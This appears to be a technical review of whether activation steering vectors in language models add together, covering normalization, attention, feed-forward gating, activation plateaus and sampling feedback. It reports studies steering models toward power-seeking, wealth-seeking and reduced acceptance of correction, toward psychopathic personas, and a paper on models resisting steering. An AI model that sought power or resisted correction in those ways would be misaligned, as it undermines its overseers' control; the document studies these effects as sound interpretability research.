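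The halfway point doesn't seem to mean "Monday or Tuesday" either. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became less certain, the activation moved along one day's radius toward the center of the circle, rather than around the circle toward the other day.

A concept whose values form a circle, such as the day of the week, can still combine with a different concept. Engels and colleagues found that an early time of day shifts the activation toward the previous day and a late time toward the next, suggesting that hours fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation with the hour (99.8 percent) lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving the activation halfway to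 the next or previous day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the part of the late-minus-early vector outside that plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Day and hour therefore occupy nearly orthogonal parts of the space.

Behaviors may also lie on curved surfaces, where the right direction for B depends on how far the activation has already moved along A. Adding two vectors computed at the same starting point can then move the activation off the surface. The error grows quickly with steering strength. On a circle of radius 10, for example, a step of 2 along a tangent ends 0.2 outside the circle, and a step of 4 ends 0.77 outside, almost four times as far.

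Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried to measure this curvature and follow it. They trained autoencoders, which compress activations to a few coordinates and then reconstruct them. They then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. The ratio was often well above 1, which they take as evidence against a linear space. But a flat surface would also give a ratio of 2 if the reconstruction doubled every distance.

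Their steering results are more direct. The method adds a vector in a space of polynomial combinations of the activation's coordinates, where a straight line corresponds to a curve in the original space. The table gives the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behavior.

| Behavior | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Llama 3.2 1B: curved | Phi-3.5 mini: straight | Phi-3.5 mini: curved |
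|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

Curved steering did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Results on open-ended answers were mixed. In the Llama model, straight steering raised a judge's rudeness score by 86 points out of 100 and curved steering raised it by 26. In Phi, straight steering raised the score by 61 points and curved steering by 100. The straight vectors had almost no effect on Phi's multiple-choice answers, so curved steering's large gains there may partly reflect a weak baseline.

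Raval and colleagues also grouped the Llama model's activations for accepting correction into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. The cluster vectors differed substantially from the overall vector, which is evidence that the best direction depends on where the activation starts. They steered toward one behavior at a time, so they didn't test whether adding a vector for one behavior changes the best direction for another.

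## Are steering effects linear at small strengths?

A short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, so the curvature that Raval and colleagues tried to follow matters less when steering is weaker. For the same reason, the effects of two vectors must add almost exactly if both strengths are low enough, but those strengths may be too low to change what the model writes.

### Why small enough effects add

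Let F be a score that depends smoothly on the activation h. For a small vector u, Taylor's formula gives

F(h + u) = F(h) + DF(h)[u] + ½ D²F(h)[u, u] + …

The first-order term, DF(h)[u], is the slope of F in the direction of u times the length of u. It is linear, so the first-order term for u + v is the sum of the terms for u and v. The second-order term is not, because

½ D²F(h)[u + v, u + v] = ½ D²F(h)[u, u] + ½ D²F(h)[v, v] + D²F(h)[u, v].

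Subtracting the separate effects of u and v leaves the interaction, which is approximately

I ≈ D²F(h)[u, v].

The interaction term measures how much the slope along u changes as the activation moves along v. Halving both strengths halves each first-order effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter. So if the slopes aren't zero, the interaction becomes negligible next to the separate effects when the strengths are small enough.

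Smoothness guarantees additivity at very low strengths even for random vectors and untrained networks, so this additivity is no evidence about how a model stores concepts. The average score over many randomly sampled answers is also smooth, because it depends on the next-token probabilities. But if the model always picks the most probable token, its output can jump when a different token becomes the most probable.

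Even if a behavior score changes linearly with the strength of each vector alone, the effects of two vectors may not add at higher strengths. Suppose the vectors have strengths x and y, and the score is x + y + xy. The score is x when y = 0 and y when x = 0, so each vector alone has a linear effect. When both are applied, the score differs from the sum of their separate effects by the interaction term, xy.

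| Strength of each vector | Predicted by adding | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 |

The effects of two vectors can also add exactly even when neither effect is linear in strength, as in F = x² + y², where x and y are the vectors' strengths. Testing each vector alone at many strengths therefore can't replace testing the two together.

### A straight line in log-odds

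Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how steering combines with examples in the prompt. They chose five personas that Llama 3.1 8B normally rejects, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They asked the model whether it would say statements such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what it wants, and recorded the probability of the "Yes" or "No" that fit the persona. Before each question they placed up to 128 example answers in character, and they also added a difference-in-means vector for the persona.

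With steering strength α and N examples, their formula for the persona's answer is

log-odds = b + aα + γNᵏ.

Here b is the starting log-odds, a and γ measure how strongly the vector and the examples affect the log-odds, and k is below 1, so each further example has a smaller effect. The steering term follows from assuming that the activation is a sum of nearly orthogonal concept directions and that the log-odds depend linearly on how much of the persona's direction the activation contains.

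For example, let b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples before the persona's answer becomes as likely as the other answer, since −4 + √16 = 0. At strength 2, it needs only four. The effects of steering and examples add in log-odds, but a small increase in either can cause a sudden change in behavior if the model is near the crossover point.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the probabilities at some strengths and used it to predict the probabilities at the others. The predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 in two other models of similar size and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The formula also predicted the crossover points, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the three smaller models.

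The range was wide enough to change the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability rose roughly linearly between strengths −1 and 1. It followed the S-shaped curve that the formula predicts up to about ±3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and up to ±1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. At much higher strengths, it moved toward chance (0.5) even with many examples in the prompt. The vector cancels the examples' effect there, which is a large interaction. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

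This is good evidence that one vector's effect is close to linear in log-odds over a useful range. It is weaker evidence that two influences add, because the fitted formula has no interaction term. A correlation of 0.98 leaves about 4 percent of the variation unexplained, which is enough to hide a sizable interaction. Also, the second influence was a set of examples rather than another vector, and the measured behavior was a single word.

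### When the scores are linear but the probabilities are not

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what steering does to every token in a simplified model. The model gives each context a vector of its own and multiplies it by a matrix to get the next-token scores, with no normalization and no layers in between. They made two main assumptions:

1. The vocabulary splits into separate concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one. A token has one fixed probability after any context from its own concept and a lower fixed probability after all others.
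2. Training is perfect, so the model gives exactly the probabilities in its training data.

Under the second assumption, steering with a difference in means multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the target concept, minus its average after the comparison contexts. Each token's log-probability before rescaling therefore changes linearly with the strength α, and the changes from two vectors add exactly.

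The probabilities behave very differently. In an invented example where the target concept is joy, M is 1 for "happy," 2 for "ecstatic" and −1 for "table."

| Strength | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "table" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

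As the joy vector's strength increases, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because the score for "ecstatic" grows faster and "ecstatic" takes its place. One copy of the vector at strength 2 raises the probability of "happy" by 0.41. Adding the effects of two such copies predicts a probability of 0.91, but the actual probability is 0.14. A researcher who tracked only the probability of "happy" would conclude that the second copy canceled the first, even though the scores added exactly.

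Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this pattern is general in their simplified model. As steering strength increases, each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that tokens with the highest M keep rising and those with the lowest M keep falling. Words for the target concept peak at higher strengths than other words, so over some range they are still becoming more likely while unrelated words are already becoming less likely. The total probability of the target concept always increases with strength, along an S-shaped curve.

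Their third theorem concerns cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next in a text. Lower is better. At low strengths, steering raises it by

½ α² × (average variance of M),

where the variance is over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. There is no term proportional to α. A perfectly trained model is already at the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, so a small step in any direction raises it only slightly, as when someone walks away from the lowest point of a valley.

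The argument that small effects add requires slopes that aren't zero. Damage to the model's predictions grows with the square of the steering strength α, so its slope at zero strength is zero. For two vectors, the damage depends on the variance of M_u + M_v. If M_u and M_v each have variance V and both vectors have strength α, the damage from each vector alone adds up to Vα², but using both causes damage of V(1 + ρ)α², where ρ is the correlation between M_u and M_v. When ρ = 1, the combined damage is twice the sum, however weak the steering is. So two vectors' effects on a behavior can add at low strengths even when their damage to the model's predictions doesn't.

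### Strength curves in eleven real models

Real language models violate all these assumptions, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to one with 8 billion. They built vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They then plotted the probabilities of the tokens that were most likely at a very high strength. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell as predicted, but a few kept rising. When the target was evil, words such as "terror" and "murderous" became the most probable.

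To estimate a concept's probability at each strength, a judge model checked whether the concept was present in 32 sampled answers to each of 12 prompts. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but less reliably than the theorem suggests. Steering at early layers gave erratic results, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the curves for lying were messier than those for joy. In some cases punctuation became the most probable token and the text became incoherent.

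One deviation came from the judge. When a small Gemma model was steered toward evil, the measured probability of evil rose, dipped and rose again as steering strength increased. At first the vector produced words such as "cold" and "sad," which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Clearer instructions to the judge removed most of the early rise. Even a curve without such deviations is weak evidence of text quality, because the original instructions had the judge count any related word, even in text that made no sense.

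The cross-entropy result was the most consistent across models. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy was lowest near zero steering strength and rose in both directions, then leveled off at very high strengths.

Ong and colleagues found that judged scores changed almost linearly with steering strength, within the range that left the text intact. This is consistent with the results of Bigelow and colleagues, but it applies to one vector at a time and doesn't show how vectors interact when added together.

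### Plateaus around real activations

Other experiments suggest that small changes to an activation have almost no effect until they reach a boundary. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of a small GPT-2 model in random directions, keeping their length fixed. They measured the change in the next-token predictions with KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. The divergence stayed near zero until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. It rose from the start when they instead rotated artificial activations, drawn at random with the same average and spread as real ones.

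Plateaus, where weak steering has little effect, had been predicted from the theory of superposition. Because concept directions overlap, each active concept also adds small unwanted components along other concepts' directions. The model may need to filter out small amounts of any concept to keep these components from building up, and it might filter out a weak steering vector in the same way.

The flat start alone isn't strong evidence, because KL divergence, like cross-entropy, has no first-order term and so starts flat for any smooth model. The comparison with artificial activations is more convincing. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) also avoided the problem by measuring the distance between final activations, which doesn't automatically start flat. They moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line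 from one prompt's value to another's. When they moved between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending with "in" instead of "very," the output stayed nearly constant, changed sharply, and then stayed nearly constant again. The output changed at an almost steady rate between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust."

The jumps became sharper in larger models and as training progressed. In untrained models the response was close to a straight line, so linearity over a wide range can reflect a lack of learned structure. Janiak and colleagues saw similar jumps in several other model families, but not in Gemma. When they changed the activation after the seventh layer instead of the first, the jump was smoother but still clear. Steering is usually applied at middle layers, so the sharper jumps seen after the first layer may overstate the problem for steering.

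In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to the feed-forward networks. Holding those networks' outputs fixed removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs fixed did not. The plateaus also appeared in a model without normalization layers.

### How a smooth response can have a threshold

A plateau doesn't contradict the result about small effects. Suppose the probability of a behavior is

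p = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 1))),

where x is the total push from all vectors. This function is smooth everywhere, but it has a threshold near x = 1. At x = 0 the probability is 0.00005. A vector that pushes by 0.6 raises it to only 0.018. Two such vectors give x = 1.2 and a probability of 0.88, whereas adding their effects predicts about 0.036.

Smoothness guarantees that the effects add approximately when the pushes are small enough, but those effects may be too small to notice. With pushes of 0.01 each, the sum of the separate effects is within about 5 percent of the actual combined effect. That combined effect is a change in probability of about 0.00001, which no experiment on sampled text would detect.

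In log-odds, however, this response is the straight line 10(x − 1), so a threshold in how often a behavior appears is compatible with the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. The plateaus in distances between activations are harder to reconcile with the formula, because distances are not probabilities and can't be converted to log-odds. These plateaus show that the later layers themselves respond unevenly, at least to changes made early in the network.

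### Two directions at once

If each vector alone leaves the activation on its plateau, the two together may push it over the edge. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where the edge lies for mixtures of two directions. They built difference-in-means vectors for 33 concepts, such as gender, wealth and languages, and paired those that were nearly orthogonal. At an early layer, they pushed activations along each direction alone and along mixtures, and recorded how far they had to go before a late activation changed by a set amount. Let r be the amount of the first direction as a fraction of what it needs alone, and s the same fraction for the second. They found that the edge lies approximately where

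rᵖ + sᵖ = 1.

The value of p would be 2 if only the overall size of the push mattered, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity, and infinite if each direction had a threshold unaffected by the other. For concept vectors in Gemma 2, the median p was 2.30 and the average was 2.42. Several kinds of control direction averaged between 2.03 and 2.05. Concept vectors also averaged above 2 in five other models.

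With p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions reaches the edge when each is at 74 percent of its own threshold, compared with 71 percent for p = 2. The difference matters for the theory of superposition because it suggests that the model responds differently to concept directions than to arbitrary ones, but it is small for anyone adding two vectors. With either value of p, two vectors at 80 percent of their thresholds can each have little effect alone and a large effect together.

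Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response as a distance, not a behavior, but they also printed one example of text. The model continued the prompt "The other day I met someone who" with a hungry man when they pushed toward poverty, and with a woman's earrings when they pushed toward female. When they pushed toward both, it wrote about a homeless woman who slept on the street. They caution that the plateaus might come from the model returning unusual activations to the region that ordinary text occupies, rather than from error correction.

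A steered activation may not behave like an ordinary one. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. If adding the first vector moves an activation off its plateau, where small changes have little effect, the second vector may have a larger effect than it would alone.

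### Averages can hide thresholds

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, connected the plateaus to steering. They looked for basins, which are regions where the later layers draw nearby activations together, and for the boundaries between them, where small differences grow. When they moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from English toward Chinese, the most probable next token switched to Chinese at one of these boundaries. In a related model, pushing only the activation for the first token of an answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request, and the activations for later tokens then mostly fell in that basin too.

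The distance to the boundary differs between activations, so Finlayson and colleagues chose a separate strength for each. On web text, this made the most probable token Chinese 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for the best fixed strength found on separate Wikipedia text. On new Wikipedia text, the gain was only one percentage point. Using the basins to choose a strength therefore helps, but a single well-chosen strength did almost as well.

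Strength curves may look smooth despite sharp boundaries because different prompts switch at different strengths. Suppose ten prompts each switch abruptly to a behavior, the first at a steering strength of 0.1, the second at 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. The share of prompts that show the behavior rises by 10 percentage points at each step, close to a straight line, although no single prompt responds linearly.

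Suppose we now add two vectors that each push by 0.5. Either one alone switches the first five prompts, and both together switch all ten, so the averages add exactly. But each of the first five prompts has an interaction of −1, because either vector is enough to switch it, and each of the other five has an interaction of +1, because it switches only with both. The average interaction can therefore be zero even when every prompt has a large one. Detecting these interactions requires testing each prompt with neither vector, with each one alone, and with both. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 sets of examples and noted that it describes averages better than individual results.

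## What do normalization and later layers do to a sum?

If the effects of two vectors don't add, the cause must lie between the point where a researcher adds them and the output text. Six kinds of computation happen in between, and only two of them preserve sums.

| Step | What it computes | Does a sum survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | Adds each layer's output to the running vector | Yes |
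| Normalization | Divides the vector by its own size | No |
| Attention | Averages information from other tokens, using weights that depend on the activations | No, because the weights change |
| Feed-forward network | Applies a non-linear function | No |
| Output matrix | Multiplies by fixed numbers to get scores | Yes |
| Softmax and sampling | Turns scores into probabilities and picks a token | No |

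The residual connection carries u + v intact to the last layer. But each later layer also takes the modified activation as input, and the change in its output caused by u + v need not equal the sum of the changes caused by u and v separately.

### Dividing by the length

Normalization comes first, because each attention step and feed-forward network normalizes its input before using it. The two common versions are

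LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ · x / √(average of x's squared coordinates)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of x's coordinates, and γ and β hold fixed numbers from training, one per coordinate. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that the subtraction, γ and β can all be merged into neighboring matrices. The division can't, because the divisor depends on the activation.

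Normalization divides by the length of the whole activation, so each vector's contribution depends on all the others. Suppose the original activation h and the added vectors u and v are at right angles to each other, each with length 10, and normalization rescales every activation to length 1. Adding only u gives an activation of length √(100 + 100) = 14.1, so u's contribution after rescaling is 10/14.1 = 0.71. Adding v as well raises the length to √300 = 17.3 and reduces u's contribution to 0.58, an 18 percent drop, even though u and v don't overlap.

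| Length of h | u's share alone | u's share with v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 18% |
| 30 | 0.316 | 0.302 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.0995 | 0.0990 | 0.5% |

So even orthogonal vectors reduce each other's share, but the reduction matters only when the vectors are large relative to the activation. A researcher can find which row of the table applies by measuring the lengths before steering. If v instead points against h and shortens it from 10 to 5, u's share rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

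### When the prompt stops mattering

The same division also dilutes h, which carries the information from the prompt. In the first row, h's share falls from 1 to 0.71 with one vector and to 0.58 with two. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved what happens if steering strength keeps growing. If a researcher adds αv to every token's activation at some layer, the activation after the last layer is

h + αv + R(α),

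where R(α) is the total of everything the later layers add. The proof then takes three steps.

1. Each later layer normalizes its input, so it receives a vector of limited size however large α is. Its output therefore has a maximum size too, and so does the total R(α).
2. As α grows, αv becomes much longer than h and R(α) combined. After the final normalization, their shares shrink toward zero and the result approaches LN(v), where LN is the normalization layer.
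3. The output matrix W turns this into the scores W · LN(v).

The prompt does not appear in that expression, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities after every prompt. (With LayerNorm, this holds only if v's coordinates are not all equal, since subtracting their average would otherwise leave zero.) The limit explains why cross-entropy leveled off at very high strengths in their experiments. Similarly, when Finlayson and colleagues moved activations very far along a straight line, a block of layers came close to adding one constant vector to its input.

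The result extends to two vectors by replacing αv with αu + βv. If both strengths grow together, the scores approach W · LN(αu + βv), and only the ratio of α to β matters. Doubling both changes nothing, while doubling one shifts the balance toward it. For orthogonal vectors of equal length and equal strength, RMSNorm gives

LN(u + v) = 0.71 · (LN(u) + LN(v)),

so the scores are 71 percent of the sum of the scores that each vector would approach alone.

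In this limit, the effects can't add for every prompt, whatever the vectors are. Adding the separate effects predicts a score of Y_u + Y_v − Y_0, where Y_0 is the unsteered score and depends on the prompt. The actual score with both vectors doesn't depend on the prompt, so if the prediction is right for one prompt, it is wrong for any other with a different Y_0.

### GPT-2 without normalization

Baroni and colleagues made it possible to test how much normalization matters. In four GPT-2 models, they replaced division by each activation's own standard deviation with division by a fixed average, changing one normalization layer at a time and briefly retraining the model after each change. On filtered text, the finished models' cross-entropy was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's, although the models were overconfident in their predictions.

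Researchers removed one attention head's output from the final activation in the original small GPT-2 and measured the change in the correct token's score. They compared this change with an estimate that kept normalization's divisor fixed. The estimate was off by 49 percent of the average effect in this model, but it was exact in the model without normalization.

The divisor also rescales the score that comes from h, which is one likely reason the error is 49 percent when the dilution is only half a percent. Suppose h has length 100 and gives a token a score of 20, and u has length 10 and should add 0.2. Adding u lengthens the activation by 0.5 percent, which lowers h's contribution by 0.1 and cancels half the expected gain. The interaction between u and v is still very small. Adding both lowers h's contribution by 0.197, compared with 0.199 for the sum of the two separate losses. An estimate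 can therefore be badly wrong about each vector's effect even when the two effects nearly add.

In a second test, deeper in the network, Baroni and colleagues replaced an activation between layers with one from a different prompt and compared the resulting change in output with a straight-line estimate based on the slope. Removing normalization did not make this estimate more accurate. Other non-linear steps must therefore be enough to make the response non-linear, at least in GPT-2 and for changes as large as the difference between two prompts. Nobody seems to have run the two-by-two design on these models, although they are public. Comparing the interaction with and without normalization would show directly how much of it comes from the division.

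### What attention does with two vectors

An attention head computes a query q from the current token's activation, and a key k and a value from the activation of each token it can attend to. The dot product q · k is that token's attention score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

Suppose steering changes the query by a and every key by the same vector b. The score for token j becomes

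(q + a) · (k_j + b) = q · k_j + a · k_j + (q + a) · b.

The last term is the same for every token, so softmax cancels it. *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding vectors directly to the keys leaves the attention weights unchanged for this reason, whereas adding a vector to the query shifts attention toward tokens whose keys align with it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) states that steering the query changes the weights only if the change in score differs between tokens.

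With two steering vectors, the changes to the query add, and so do the shifts a_u · k_j and a_v · k_j in the attention scores, but the changes in the attention weights don't. Suppose two tokens start with equal scores and each vector raises the first token's score by 2. The first token's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one vector and to 0.98 with both. Adding the two separate increases to 0.50 would give 1.26, but a weight can't exceed 1.

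The cancellation fails when steering doesn't change every key equally. If a researcher adds the vectors only after the prompt, as Panickssery and colleagues did, the keys of the prompt's tokens don't change. The leftover term for the answer's tokens is then (q + a_u + a_v) · (b_u + b_v), which contains the products a_u · b_v and a_v · b_u, so the two vectors interact even before softmax. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the same added vector affects near and distant tokens differently.

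Changes in attention weights hardly matter for at least one behavior, refusal. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models toward or away from refusal while holding every attention weight at its unsteered value. The steering lost only 8.83 percent of its performance, and most of its effect traveled through the values and the feed-forward networks. With the attention weights fixed, an attention head only multiplies matrices and averages, and both operations preserve sums. For refusal, attention may therefore pass on two vectors almost additively after normalization.

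That finding covers a single behavior and one vector at a time. A behavior that depends on which parts of the prompt the model attends to could be affected more. *Don't Lose Focus* reports that directly steering queries drew attention away from task-relevant tokens, more often as steering strength increased.

### Products in the feed-forward network

Many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, use gated feed-forward networks. Each unit computes two numbers from the normalized activation, a gate g and a content value c. It passes g through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by c. When g is clearly positive, the output is close to g · c.

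Suppose g and c both start at 1, u raises the gate to 2, and v raises the content to 2.

| Vectors added | Gate | Content | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| v | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The separate effects add up to 3, so the interaction is +1. It would be zero if u and v affected different units, which is one way unrelated behaviors could combine more easily. But u and v can be orthogonal and still affect the same unit, one through its gate and the other through its content.

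Shinkle and Heimersheim found that activation plateaus come from the feed-forward networks, which suggests that these networks are a major source of non-additivity. The plateaus also become more pronounced with more layers between the change and the measurement, which is why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured theirs at the second-to-last layer. Adding two vectors later in the network should therefore reduce the interaction between them, but it also leaves fewer layers to turn the vectors into behavior.

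### Layers that cancel earlier layers

Later layers also remove part of what earlier ones add. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output tended to point against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and developed as training continued.

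To check that the next layer was responding to the first, they rescaled the first layer's output. Doubling it made the next layer's output oppose it more strongly. Removing it could even make the next layer's output point in the direction of the removed vector. Between these extremes, the cosine similarity between the next layer's output and the original vector changed almost linearly with the scale.

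Effects can still add when the next layer cancels part of each vector. If the layer removes 40 percent of any vector added before it, then 60 percent of u and 60 percent of v survive, whether they are added separately or together. An interaction appears when the cancellation has a limit. Suppose the next layer can remove at most one unit along some direction, and u and v each push one unit that way. Either vector alone leaves nothing, but the two together leave one unit. Patrawala and colleagues found that the cancellation began to weaken when they amplified a layer's output beyond about twice its normal size. They suggest that this may be why some steering needs very high strengths.

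The correction is also selective. In a matrix approximation of the next layer, the strongest parts of the previous layer's output tended to fall into two groups. The next layer canceled one group almost completely and strengthened the other by about half. If steering vectors are treated the same way, two vectors added at equal strength could have very different strengths one layer later.

This evidence is indirect, because Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the model's own outputs instead of adding steering vectors. The mechanism also can't fully explain plateaus, because they did not find it in GPT-2, where Heimersheim and Mendel had found plateaus.

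Finlayson and colleagues found another sign of correction in the lengths of activations. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer. Artificial ones with the same average and spread often shrank at first, which requires a layer's output to point against its input. After more layers, they grew at nearly the same rate as real ones. The researchers interpret this as the network moving unusual activations back toward ordinary ones. A sum of two strong vectors is more likely to be unusual than either vector alone, so later layers might remove more of it.

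### Predicting the effect from the output matrix

After all these non-linear steps, it is surprising that a method that ignores most of them predicts steering well. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, treats the model's final step as approximately linear. If C stands for the last normalization followed by the output matrix, the approximation for a steering vector d is

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

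If it held, the scores for two vectors would be C(h) + C(u) + C(v), and their effects would add.

Billa's main measure applies C to the unsteered activations after each layer and counts how often the right answer is already the top token. Billa tested this on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, such as whether a number is odd or even. In five models, the highest accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest increase in the target word's probability from steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The score that C(d) gives the target word, which tests the approximation more directly, had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

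These correlations don't establish that the approximation is accurate. The better predictor doesn't involve a steering vector at all, so it can't show that C(h + d) splits into two parts. The approximation also can't be right about size. Because C normalizes its input, C(d) and C(2d) are identical, although doubling the strength clearly changes the output. For RMSNorm, the exact formula is

C(h + d) = (|h| / |h + d|) · C(h) + (|d| / |h + d|) · C(d),

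where |x| is the length of x. If h has length 100 and d has length 10 at a right angle to it, the weights are 0.995 and 0.0995, not 1 and 1. So C(d) can indicate which words a vector favors, but not by how much. With two vectors, each part is divided by |h + u + v|, which is the dilution from the earlier example.

Billa reports several cases where the prediction fails:

- For number parity in one test, the measure was moderately high, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003. The word "odd" ranked 13,440th among the words that C(d) favored.
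- For gender, C(d) correctly favored "she," but that word already had a probability of about 0.4, and steering added only 0.012.
- Concepts that the measure rates near zero almost never respond to steering, which inflates the correlation. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two models, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher in three others.

The approximation also fails in the early and middle layers because it leaves out everything the remaining layers compute. In a 26-layer Gemma model, the measure was zero up to layer 15 on all five of Billa's broader tasks, such as arithmetic and geography. Adding a vector for Paris at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris," but adding the same kind of vector at layer 13 had no effect.

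Yet behavior vectors often work best at middle layers, and Billa's example of steering refusal worked there too. Later layers must then turn the vector into words that express the behavior. The approximation therefore works best for single-word answers and late layers. It gives little reason to expect additivity for behaviors such as brevity or flattery, which Billa didn't test.

### Feedback through the text

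Sampling adds one more non-linear step, and the whole process repeats for every token. Each token the model picks becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change early in an answer can alter everything after it.

Suppose a model begins an answer in English and has some chance of switching to French at each token. Once it switches, it continues in French because the latest text is French. Two different vectors each raise the chance to 1 percent per token when added alone, and to 2 percent when added together, so their effects on each token add exactly. The table shows the percentage of answers that have switched.

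| Tokens written | One vector | Both vectors | Predicted by adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 86.7 | 126.8 |

The effects nearly add in short answers but clearly don't in long ones, so the interaction researchers measure can depend on where they cut off the answers.

Two behaviors can also interfere through the text alone. If one of these French vectors is combined with a brevity vector that cuts answers from 100 tokens to 10, the share of answers that switch to French falls from 63 to 10 percent. The French vector's effect on each token is just as strong, but each answer has fewer tokens in which the switch could happen.

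Feedback can strengthen or counteract steering. Feedback may partly explain why steering only the first token of an answer was enough to produce a refusal in the experiment by Finlayson and colleagues. The steered activation could also have influenced later tokens directly through attention, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes steered models that went off topic and then corrected themselves partway through an answer. Some internal features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary answers. After the correction began, they were still 2.1 times as active as in ordinary answers, and the steering still had some effect. If such corrections begin only when the text is far enough off topic, adding two vectors could trigger a correction that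 neither vector triggers alone.

Researchers can remove this feedback by giving the model the same written answer in all four conditions of the two-by-two design and comparing only its next-token log-odds at each position. Cheng and colleagues did this for single vectors, running the same answer through the model with and without steering. If two effects add on fixed text but not in freely written answers, the interaction comes from sampling and feedback, and changing the vectors' directions may do little to remove it.

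## Is subtracting a behavior the reverse of adding it?

Researchers sometimes compare a steering vector to a slider: adding it gives more of a behavior, and subtracting it gives less. If a score F responds linearly, adding and subtracting the same vector should change it by equal and opposite amounts:

F(h − v) − F(h) = −(F(h + v) − F(h)).

This is a special case of additivity in which the two vectors are v and −v. Adding both leaves the activation unchanged, so if their effects are additive, the separate effects must sum to zero. The interaction is therefore I = 2Y_0 − Y_+ − Y_−, where Y_0 is the average score with no vector added, and Y_+ and Y_− are the average scores with v added and with v subtracted.

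A vector that fails this test has a nonlinear effect, but passing doesn't prove that the effect is linear. For example, x³ changes by equal and opposite amounts on either side of zero but is not a straight line. Vectors also pass more easily at low strengths, because the first-order effect of a small vector reverses with its sign. Damage to the model's predictions grows with the square of the strength, so it doesn't reverse.

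### Three operations called removal

"Removing" a behavior can mean three different operations. All of them concern the amount of v in the activation h, which is

a = (h · v) / (v · v).

1. Subtraction replaces h with h − αv, which lowers the amount by α.
2. Deletion replaces h with h − av, which sets the amount to zero.
3. Moving to a reference replaces h with h − av + a₀v, which sets the amount to a₀. This reference amount often comes from examples without the behavior.

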